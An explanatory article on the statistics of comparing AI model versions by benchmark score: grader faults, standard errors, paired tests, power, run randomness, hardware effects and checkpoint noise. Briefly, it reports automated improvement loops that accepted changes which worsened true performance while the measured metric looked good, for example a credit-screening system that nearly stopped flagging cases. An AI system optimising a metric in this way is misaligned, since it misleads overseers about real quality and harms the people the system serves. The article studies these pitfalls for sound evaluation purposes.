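# How Reliable Are Evaluations Used to Choose Between Versions of an AI Model?

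## What does it mean to choose between model versions by a score?

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in which someone gives the model an input and applies a rule to its output to decide how well it did. A benchmark is a collection of such tests with a way of turning the results into a score. Developers use benchmarks to compare their models with other companies' models. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, that developers may also run benchmarks regularly during development because they are fairly quick and cheap. At that stage, developers often compare a model with an altered copy of itself and use the scores to help decide which to keep.

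The version with the higher score may be better. It may also have scored higher by luck, because of a fault in the grading that favours it, or because long tuning against the same test improved its performance on that test and little else.

### Versions and promotions

A version is any state of a model or system that a developer could deploy. Training produces a series of versions, because developers save the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at intervals and could deploy any of these saved copies, called checkpoints. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, produces more.

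Users interact with more than a model's parameters, though. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, as a model coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A change to either the model or the scaffold, even one new line in a prompt, makes a different system and therefore a new version. They say scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse, while parameter changes are slower but more stable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that an evaluation of an agent measures the model and its scaffold together.

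The version now in use is the incumbent, and a version that might replace it is a candidate. Promotion is the decision to replace the incumbent with a candidate. Before promoting a candidate, the developer would like to know each version's true performance, which is the average score it would get over all the tasks its makers intend it for. Nobody can observe true performance directly, because those tasks include some that users haven't thought of yet. A false promotion is the promotion of a candidate whose true performance is no better than the incumbent's.

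Such mistakes happen to careful developers. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the standing prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The company had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. While investigating users' complaints, it then ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The models' parameters were not involved. The aim was to shorten answers, so the score was expected to stay the same rather than rise, and the 3% figure is subject to measurement error. Still, for coding quality, this looks like a false promotion that the original tests were too narrow to catch.

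### Four kinds of grader

When a task has a definite right answer, a program can grade it by comparing the output with an answer key or, for programming tasks, by running the submitted code against tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, agents work on real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that worked before. This kind of grading is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that comes in an unexpected form.

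The scoring can also be wrong on a large share of a benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks, in which five software engineers reviewed each suspect task. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct solutions because they required details that the task description never mentioned. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

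Many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving advice, have no answer key. For these, developers often use a judge, a language model that grades other models' answers by marking each one or picking the better of two. An early example is MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers. A judge can grade many free-form answers, but it may give different verdicts on the same answer, and Anthropic advises in its guide that judges be checked against human experts.

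People can do the grading. Chatbot Arena asks the public which of two models' answers they prefer and converts the votes into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. Human graders are the usual standard for checking other grading methods, but they are slow and expensive. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the field for treating human ratings as direct measures of quality, when the ratings also depend on the raters' behaviour and on how hard the items are.

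Finally, a self-improving system may write its own tests, which saves human labour but leaves the system without an independent check. The same difficulty arose in the 1980s with EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues recount that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove the unproductive changes.

### What a score is made of

Whatever the grader, the score comes from a test set, the finite collection of tasks on which a developer compares versions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's introduction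 to the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. True performance also covers the tasks people bring to a product, which may not resemble the benchmark at all.

To estimate it, developers can use a held-out set of tasks that played no part in building or choosing the version. NIST began a similar programme in July 2026. According to PYMNTS in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026), it tests models on datasets that their developers cannot access, so that the questions cannot enter the training data.

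A simple sum relates the score to what it is supposed to measure:

measured score = true performance + systematic error + random error

Random error varies between independent repetitions of the test and averages out to zero. It comes from chance in which tasks the test includes, from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and from any inconsistency in the grader. Systematic error stays the same when the test is repeated. It can come from a wrong answer key or a judge that favors long answers.

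Averaging deals with these two errors very differently. Write $T$ for true performance, $b$ for the systematic error and $e_1, \dots, e_k$ for the random errors in $k$ independent runs. The average score is

$$\bar{S} = T + b + \frac{e_1 + \dots + e_k}{k}.$$

If each random error has a standard deviation (a typical size) of $\sigma$, the average of $k$ of them has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, which shrinks toward zero as $k$ grows. The systematic error $b$ stays the same. Suppose a version's true performance is 60%, its systematic error is +2 points and its random error is typically 2 points. A single run will usually land between 60% and 64%. The average of 16 runs will usually land between 61.5% and 62.5%, and more runs will bring it closer to 62%, which is still 2 points too high.

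The benefit of repeating a test also depends on what the tester repeats. Running the same tasks again averages out the model's inconsistency but not the luck of the task selection. New tasks reduce that luck, but they don't reduce a judge's leaning toward a particular system. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this leaning with 350,000 verdicts from a panel of nine judges. Because it shrinks with the number of judges and not with the number of tasks, there is a limit to how reliable a single judge's marks can be, however many tasks are added. On MT-Bench, that limit was below 0.8, the conventional standard, at which real differences between systems make up 80% of the variation in their average scores. The limit was 0.60 with judges from the whole panel and 0.798 with the six current models in it, so better judges nearly reached the standard. When judges picked the better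 of two answers instead of giving marks, the limit rose to 0.986.

Anand also found a problem with the repeated tests. The service that passed requests to the judges was storing their replies, and at first it returned an identical stored reply in 99.8% of the repeated cases. These repeats showed nothing about the judges' consistency, but they could have been mistaken for evidence that the judges were perfectly consistent.

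### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Choosing between versions is in one respect easier than measuring either of them, because only the difference counts:

$$S_B - S_A = (T_B - T_A) + (b_B - b_A) + (e_B - e_A).$$

A systematic error that affects both versions equally doesn't change the difference between their scores. For example, a broken task that neither version can pass lowers both scores by the same amount. Errors that affect one version more than the other can distort the comparison. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who found what looked like a substantial gain for a newer model on a test involving database queries. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the testing software. Once the engineer fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

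This cancelling may partly explain why benchmarks have served the field as well as they have. In a 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He believes they are fundamentally broken but can be repaired, and that they have driven progress anyway. As examples of their influence, the magazine cites a poor result on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987, which helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012, which set off the deep learning boom.

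In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed over them for years, when according to statistical theory they should have kept them locked away. Yet the ImageNet ranking of models largely held on other datasets, even on one that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, although the accuracy figures did not carry over. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the error was common to all the models.

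The stability of the ImageNet rankings is only limited support for choosing between versions by score, for two reasons. Hardt himself thinks that this stability has weakened for language models, since they train on much of the internet and a worse model may have seen more material like the test. Also, the ImageNet rankings compared distinct designs, whereas two versions of one model may be nearly the same, so a much smaller error can put them in the wrong order. Anand's data also support caution, since real differences between ten current frontier models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in individual marks on three of the four sets of tasks.

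Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose a team tests ten candidates that are all exactly as good as the incumbent. On average, about half will score higher by chance. A rule that promotes any higher-scoring candidate therefore selects those with more favourable errors, and every promotion is false. Even when some candidates really are better, the winners' scores still tend to be inflated by luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *Regimes* (2026), which describes an automated improvement loop, shows that this can happen even with a check on a held-out set. The loop promoted any candidate that did no worse than the incumbent on that set, and when the incumbent's score was already high, some of the promotions were within the noise.

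### A lead of fifteen tasks

An invented case will make the problem concrete. A company has a programming assistant, version A, and a test set of 500 tasks with program tests as the grader. A solves 300 of them, or 60%. An engineer proposes version B, which solves 315, or 63%. Task by task, the results look like this:

| | A solves | A fails |
|---|---|---|
| **B solves** | 257 | 58 |
| **B fails** | 43 | 142 |

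The two versions score the same on 399 tasks. On the other 101, B wins 58 and A wins 43, which accounts for B's entire lead of 15. If eight of B's wins had gone to A instead, A would be ahead by one.

Should B replace A? If B really is three points better, keeping A would leave users without a solution to three more tasks in every hundred. But if this test set had the same share of broken tasks as SWE-Bench Pro, about 150 of the 500 would be faulty, ten times B's lead of 15, and the faults might not affect both versions equally. The table also doesn't show whether B was the only candidate or the best of forty, or whether its designer had never seen these 500 tasks or had spent a month studying A's failures on them.

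### What depends on the answer

Companies also use evaluation scores to make more consequential decisions than choosing between model versions. OpenAI says its evaluation results inform deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamental to deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act.

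Increasingly, no person looks at the table. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. Karpathy (2026) says the agent trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, the 20 changes also sped up training of a somewhat larger model by 11%, so they cannot all have been luck.

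In other loops, the agent improves itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) presents AIDE², an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the changes that do best on hidden evaluations. In eight days of running unattended, it made seven successive improvements, and the gains carried over to four held-out benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) gave 13 leading models 45 AI research tasks, each with a working baseline to improve, and scored the results on hidden tests. Even the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed on average only 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score.

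A loop that accepts changes on poor evidence can do harm quickly. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tested a loop that adjusts a screening system for credit decisions. The loop could detect the system's false alarms, but mostly could not detect the cases that the system should have flagged and did not. Without a check on new versions, the loop accepted 309 changes that increased the true error. In one setting, the system came to miss an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, while its false alarm rate looked ideal because it had almost stopped flagging cases. With a check, the loop accepted 144 changes from the same sources of proposals over 90 runs, none of them wrongly.

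## How large must a difference in score be before it is more than chance?

In the invented case, version B solved 15 more of the 500 tasks than version A. Whether that lead is more than chance depends on how much a single version's score would vary if someone repeated the test. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score over many repeats. Each repeat here uses 500 new tasks of the same kind, and the version attempts each task once.

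### The error of a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from an unlimited stock of similar tasks. Let $p$ be the chance that a version solves a task drawn from that stock, and write 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. A single result then has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Variances of independent results add up, so the number of solved tasks out of $n$ has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is that number divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of what remains:

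$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

We don't know $p$, so we use the observed score as an estimate. For A, this gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 500} = 0.022$, or 2.2 points, and B's is almost the same.

By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For A, it runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. If someone repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true $p$.

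Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, halving it takes four times as many tasks. The formula measures only random error, not errors caused by a skewed choice of tasks or a broken grader.

### The error of a difference

Suppose A and B had each faced their own 500 tasks. Their errors would then be independent, and the variances would add:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = 3.1 \text{ points.}$$

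B's lead of 3 points is about one standard error, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to +9. By this calculation, the test provides very little evidence that B is better.

But A and B faced the same tasks, so the developer can make a paired comparison. Take the difference between the two results on each task. It is +1 on the 58 tasks that only B solved, −1 on the 43 that only A solved, and 0 on the other 399. The average difference is 0.03, the average squared difference is 101/500 = 0.202, and the variance is $0.202 - 0.03^2 = 0.2011$. Therefore

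$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2011}{500}} = 2.0 \text{ points,}$$

and the interval shrinks to between −0.9 and +6.9. It still includes zero.

The improvement comes from the covariance, which measures how far the two versions succeed and fail on the same tasks:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B-A) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The results of A and B have a correlation of 0.57, and the covariance term removes more than half the variance of the difference. An easy task helps both versions and a hard one hurts both, so neither affects the difference much. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra runs, but it does need the result for each task, which a table of total scores doesn't contain.

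When only total scores are public, a reader can use the standard error of one model's score to estimate the standard error of the difference between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, computed paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that these two standard errors were close on most benchmarks. In the invented table, the standard error is 2.0 points for the difference and 2.2 for a single score. If a system scored about 60% on 500 tasks, the reader can therefore estimate that a rival needs a lead of roughly 4.3 points (1.96 × 2.2) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

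For pass-or-fail tasks there is also an exact calculation that makes no use of the bell curve. The 399 tasks on which A and B had the same result carry no information about which is better. If the two versions are equally good, each of the other 101 is a coin toss. The sign test asks how often 101 fair tosses would give B at least 58 wins:

$$P(\text{at least } 58) = \sum_{k=58}^{101} \binom{101}{k} \frac{1}{2^{101}} \approx 0.08.$$

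If the two versions were equally good, B would lead by at least this much in about one comparison out of twelve. This probability is one-sided because it counts only leads for B. Including equally large leads for A would double it to 0.16. For the one-sided probability to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05, B would have needed 60 wins to A's 41, a lead of 3.8 points. These figures assume that B was the only candidate. If B was picked as the best of many, it would need to pass a stricter test.

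Calculating the chance that B is no better requires an assumption about how good candidates usually are, so the probability of 0.08 does not mean that this chance is 8%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend Bayesian methods, which make this assumption explicit and then give the probability that one model beats the other. If every possible share of wins for B among the disagreements seemed equally likely before the test, its 58 wins out of 101 give a probability of about 93% that B is the better version. An engineer whose last thirty proposals all made no difference should put the figure lower.

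### How many tasks does a three-point gain take?

A lead that fails the test may still be real. Power is the probability that a comparison will detect a true gain of a given size. Suppose B really is 3 points better and the developer promotes it only if its lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 3.9 points on 500 tasks. The comparison then has a power of only about 32%, so the developer will turn down a real improvement about 68% of the time.

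To raise the power to 80%, the true gain $\delta$ must lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So $\delta$ must equal $(1.96 + 0.84)$ standard errors. Writing $v$ for the variance of the difference on a single task, and solving for the number of tasks, gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, v}{\delta^2}.$$

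With $\delta = 0.03$ and the paired variance of 0.2011, detecting the gain takes about 1,750 tasks. Without pairing, $v$ is 0.473 and it takes about 4,100. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a gain of one point instead of three would take nine times as many tasks, which is nearly 16,000 even with pairing.

In a similar example with different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gain takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Benchmarks for agents are usually smaller. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and Wang notes that Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has fewer than 100. On 500 tasks, two versions that disagree as often as A and B must differ by 5.6 points for a developer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

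Once several systems can solve some of a benchmark's tasks some of the time, a single success is no longer surprising, and comparing those systems takes the usual number of tasks even if the tasks are hard. One argument for small benchmarks is that hard tasks carry more information, since nobody solves them by guessing. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, such as a solution to an important open problem, which is convincing by itself.

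### When the bell curve fails

On a test of a few dozen tasks, the interval becomes unreliable. The formula estimates the standard error from the observed score, and the estimate shrinks towards zero as the score nears 0% or 100%. A version that fails all 20 tasks on a test gets an interval of zero width, even though 20 failures don't prove that it can never succeed.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every value of $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, calculating the standard error from that value of $p$ instead of from the score. For 0 out of 20, it runs from 0% to 16%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all values of $p$ as equally likely also ends at 16%.

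Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how much this matters. They drew 100 true success rates and, for each, generated 200 artificial test sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the normal "95%" intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. They did worse at the smaller sizes, as did the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the results. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95%.

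The paper gives no sample size above which the normal interval is safe, because the threshold depends on the case and the better methods are just as easy to use. For A and B, with 500 tasks and scores near 60%, the choice of method hardly matters.

When two scores are near zero, one can be double the other by chance. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 long tasks in business software. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed four (3.8%) and its successor, GPT-5.5, completed two (1.9%). The Wilson intervals overlap widely, at 1.5% to 9.3% and 0.5% to 6.6%. Even if GPT-5.5's two tasks were among GPT-5.4's four, a one-sided sign test on the other two would give a p-value of 0.25. The benchmark also awards partial credit for steps completed, and on that measure GPT-5.5 led by 43.8% to 37.0%. Partial credit draws more information from each long task than pass or fail does, but it also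 rewards unfinished work that a user might find useless.

### Related tasks count for less

All the formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent. Many tests include several questions about the same thing, which breaks this assumption. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get all the questions about it wrong, so the tenth question about a passage adds much less information than the first.

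Miller's remedy is to group related questions into clusters and let each cluster count as a unit. For every question in cluster $c$, subtract the overall score from the result, then add up these deviations and call the total $D_c$. The standard error becomes

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, their deviations add up in $D_c$ and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. For Anthropic's models, accounting for clusters roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34, so its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

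When comparing versions, the developer applies the same correction to the task-by-task differences. Suppose the 500 programming tasks came from 50 software projects, ten from each, and the differences within a project had a correlation of 0.1. For clusters of equal size $m$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, which is 1.9 here. The paired standard error would rise from 2.0 points to 2.8, only slightly less than B's lead. However, the correction needs many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters performed well.

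Developers do choose between versions on tests this small. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a nightly test that compares successive versions of a commercial coding agent on 32 sessions. Each of 16 scenarios is played once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one, so the sessions form at most 16 independent clusters. If versions disagreed as often as A and B do, a pass-or-fail test with 32 independent tasks would have a standard error of about 8 points. The AgentLens marks are graded, which should make the error smaller. The paper cites low variation between runs as a sign that the test is stable. This is evidence that rerunning the same 16 scenarios would give similar marks, but another 16 could still rank the versions differently.

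### Why an identical version scores differently each time

Language models normally choose each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the same version can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

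Nothing changed between the ten runs of each combination, but the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with one scaffold, and its single runs ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%. The gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a fairer measure. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero, with standard deviations above 1.5 points in some combinations. Temperature controls how far the model departs from its most probable next token, so a setting of zero should remove the randomness by making the model always choose that token. But computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests together. The tiny differences that result can change which token is most probable.

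One changed token can then alter everything after it, because the model reads its own earlier output. In one case at temperature zero, two runs on a task from the web framework Django matched for 93 tokens. In the first run, the model then planned to search for a class, looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it planned to check the source code, searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Across the experiment, runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. Longer tasks leave more room for an early difference to grow, although Bjarnason and colleagues did not test whether variation rises with length.

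Lowering the temperature also changes the system under test. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller had warned against lowering the temperature for this reason, and because it can increase the variance between questions. If a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeated runs cannot reduce. When a model answers in a single token, Miller recommends recording the probability it gives to the right answer, which removes the random draw without changing the model.

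Averaging several runs is the more general solution. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that differences between the agent set-ups it compared accounted for about 39% of the variation among single runs on three tasks. The rest came from variation between runs of the same set-up. If the set-ups' share is $\rho$ for one run, it is $k\rho / (1 + (k-1)\rho)$ for an average of $k$ runs. Averaging five runs would raise the share from 39% to about 76%, and seven runs would be needed to pass 80%.

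### The machine as part of the test

Agents install software and run programs, so the computer they work on affects whether they succeed. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, scaffold and tasks, and changed only the computing resources. The six settings ranged from the benchmark's recommended amounts, strictly enforced, to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest setting, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

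Under strict limits, the system shut down a task if it used too much memory even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed through such faults. Allowing three times the recommended amounts cut these failures to 2.1%, but the change in score stayed within the noise because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the faults fell, because agents could use approaches that the limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a standard set of data science tools, which exhausts the memory under tight limits. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

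The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. The company advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on public rankings unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but did not measure the effect.

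Hardware differences cause a systematic error, most of which cancels if A and B run on identical machines, unless the two versions use the machine differently. If B tends to install large packages and A doesn't, a test machine with ample resources will favour B, and customers with small machines won't see the gain.

Scores can also depend on how the tester accesses the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that scores for the same open model changed with the company hosting it, since some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. By contrast, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond when the prompt and temperature were changed, and Epoch AI could not distinguish even that spread from chance. The standard error of a single score near 77% on 198 questions is 3 points.

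### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores also rise and fall from one training checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) followed the last 30 checkpoints of a small model with a billion parameters. The highest and lowest accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, differed by 1.7 points.

Whether this variation is noise depends on the decision. If a developer wants to deploy one of the 30 checkpoints, some of the variation may reflect real differences between them, because their parameters differ. But developers also use small models to choose between training datasets before training a large model. For that purpose the variation is noise, because stopping the training slightly earlier or later could have changed which dataset scored higher.

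Heineman and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which such choices are reliable. They define noise as the standard deviation of the score over a model's final checkpoints, and signal as the largest difference in score between any two models trained with similar amounts of computing. They divide both by the average score to make benchmarks with different scales comparable. Using models trained on 25 datasets, they then measured how often the scores of two small models put their datasets in the same order as the scores of two larger models did. They call this share the decision accuracy. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, though neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone.

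On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ratio was 1.2 and the small models picked the better dataset 46% of the time, which is worse than chance. Small models solve so few of these problems that accuracy is a poor measure of their ability. When Heineman and colleagues instead measured the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, the ratio rose to 7.0 and decision accuracy to 76.7%. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints also helped, though less, raising decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Dropping tasks could also help. Using only 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, gave better decisions than using the whole test.

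This last result is consistent with the formula in which more tasks always reduce the error, because the formula assumes that the extra tasks resemble the others. A subject on which scores barely differ between models, or vary at random, dilutes the rest. The ratio's noise term leaves out the error that comes from the choice of questions, since every checkpoint answers the same ones. Wang makes this objection to judging versions by their training curves, because one version's curve can lie above another's at every step if the questions happen to suit it. Heineman and colleagues answer that the ordinary standard error misses the noise between checkpoints, since scores on some benchmarks vary widely from one checkpoint to the next even when their standard errors are small. A careful developer would look at both the ratio and the standard error.

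Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, change the model before testing it. They average the parameters of the last few checkpoints, test the merged copy, and count a task as solved if at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. They measure stability with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and close to 0 if the order is random. For their largest model, the average correlation over four mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But both steps change what is being measured, so the steadier scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The merged copy differs from the checkpoint that a developer would otherwise deploy, and success in one of 16 attempts doesn't mean that a user who makes a single attempt is likely to succeed. The method is better suited to comparing training recipes than to choosing the final version.

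### More tasks or more runs?

A developer with time and money to spare can write more tasks or run the existing ones again. Miller's analysis of variance shows what each would buy. Let $x_{A,i}$ and $x_{B,i}$ be the chances that A and B solve task $i$ on a single attempt. If each version attempts each of $n$ tasks $K$ times, the variance of the difference between their scores is

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right).$$

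The term $\omega^2$ is the variance of $x_{B,i} - x_{A,i}$ across tasks, which is large when the versions are good at different tasks. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances between runs on the same task, averaged over the tasks. If a judge does the grading, its inconsistency adds to them. Adding tasks reduces the contribution of all three terms, but adding runs per task reduces only that of $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$.

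The table for A and B comes from one run each, so its variance of 0.2011 includes both the variance between runs and $\omega^2$. We can separate them by assuming that each version varies between runs as much as Devstral-2, which had a similar score. Devstral-2's standard deviation of 1.1 points over 500 tasks implies a run variance of $500 \times 0.011^2 = 0.06$ per task. The two versions together therefore contribute 0.12, which leaves 0.08 for $\omega^2$.

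| Runs per task | Standard error with 500 tasks | Tasks needed to detect 3 points (80% power) | Attempts per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| 2 | 1.7 points | 1,230 | 2,450 |
| 5 | 1.4 points | 910 | 4,550 |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 800 | 8,000 |
| Unlimited | 1.3 points | 700 | Unlimited |

Most of the benefit of repetition comes from the first few runs. If adding a new task were as easy as running an old one again, new tasks would always be better. For a fixed total of $M = nK$ attempts per version, the formula becomes $SE^2 = (K\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/M$, which is smallest when $K = 1$. Repetition makes sense because tasks are usually scarce. People have to write and check them, whereas another run takes only computing time.

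How much repetition helps depends on how similar the versions are. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Their strengths were so similar that the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the error from variation between attempts, so more attempts remove nearly all the noise. The better run led by 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per task, and by 3.5 after Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to count as more than chance if the tester uses neither pairing nor averaging. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

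Error bars that include only the run part are common and easy to misread. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs of each agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. This is correct for the 500 tasks in the benchmark, but to estimate how the agents would do on other tasks of the kind, the standard error must also include $\omega^2$. For A and B, $\omega^2$ alone contributes 1.3 points of standard error, so a 2-point lead would remain doubtful after any number of runs.

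*RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether research agents can improve themselves, has error bars of the same type. An agent called EvoScientist scored 0.5053 at the start and 0.5090 after one round of self-improvement, with standard errors of 0.0058 and 0.0035 that reflect only the variation between repeated runs. The gain is only about half the standard error of the difference, and accounting for chance in the choice of tasks could weaken the evidence further. *DeltaScience* (2026) uses a better method. It ran 11 agent configurations five times on each of 65 scientific tasks, averaged the runs, and then resampled the tasks at random 5,000 times, comparing the configurations on the same tasks each time. By this method, 45 of the 55 possible pairs differed by more than chance would explain, so a modest number of tasks can be enough when the systems' scores are far apart.

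Some errors affect a whole run at once, such as when a slow server makes many tasks time out together. Adding tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty these errors cause, but adding runs does, provided the runs take place under different conditions. Anthropic therefore suggests spreading runs over several times and days.

Comparing models regardless of scaffold has a further limit, because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, accounted for this in their analysis of 22 agent benchmarks with a term that only more scaffolds can reduce. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, and found that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.097. For complete systems, each a model with its own scaffold, reliability was already between 0.935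 and 0.994. A developer choosing what to deploy is comparing complete systems, but the systems in the study differed widely, and reliability would be lower for two versions as close as A and B.

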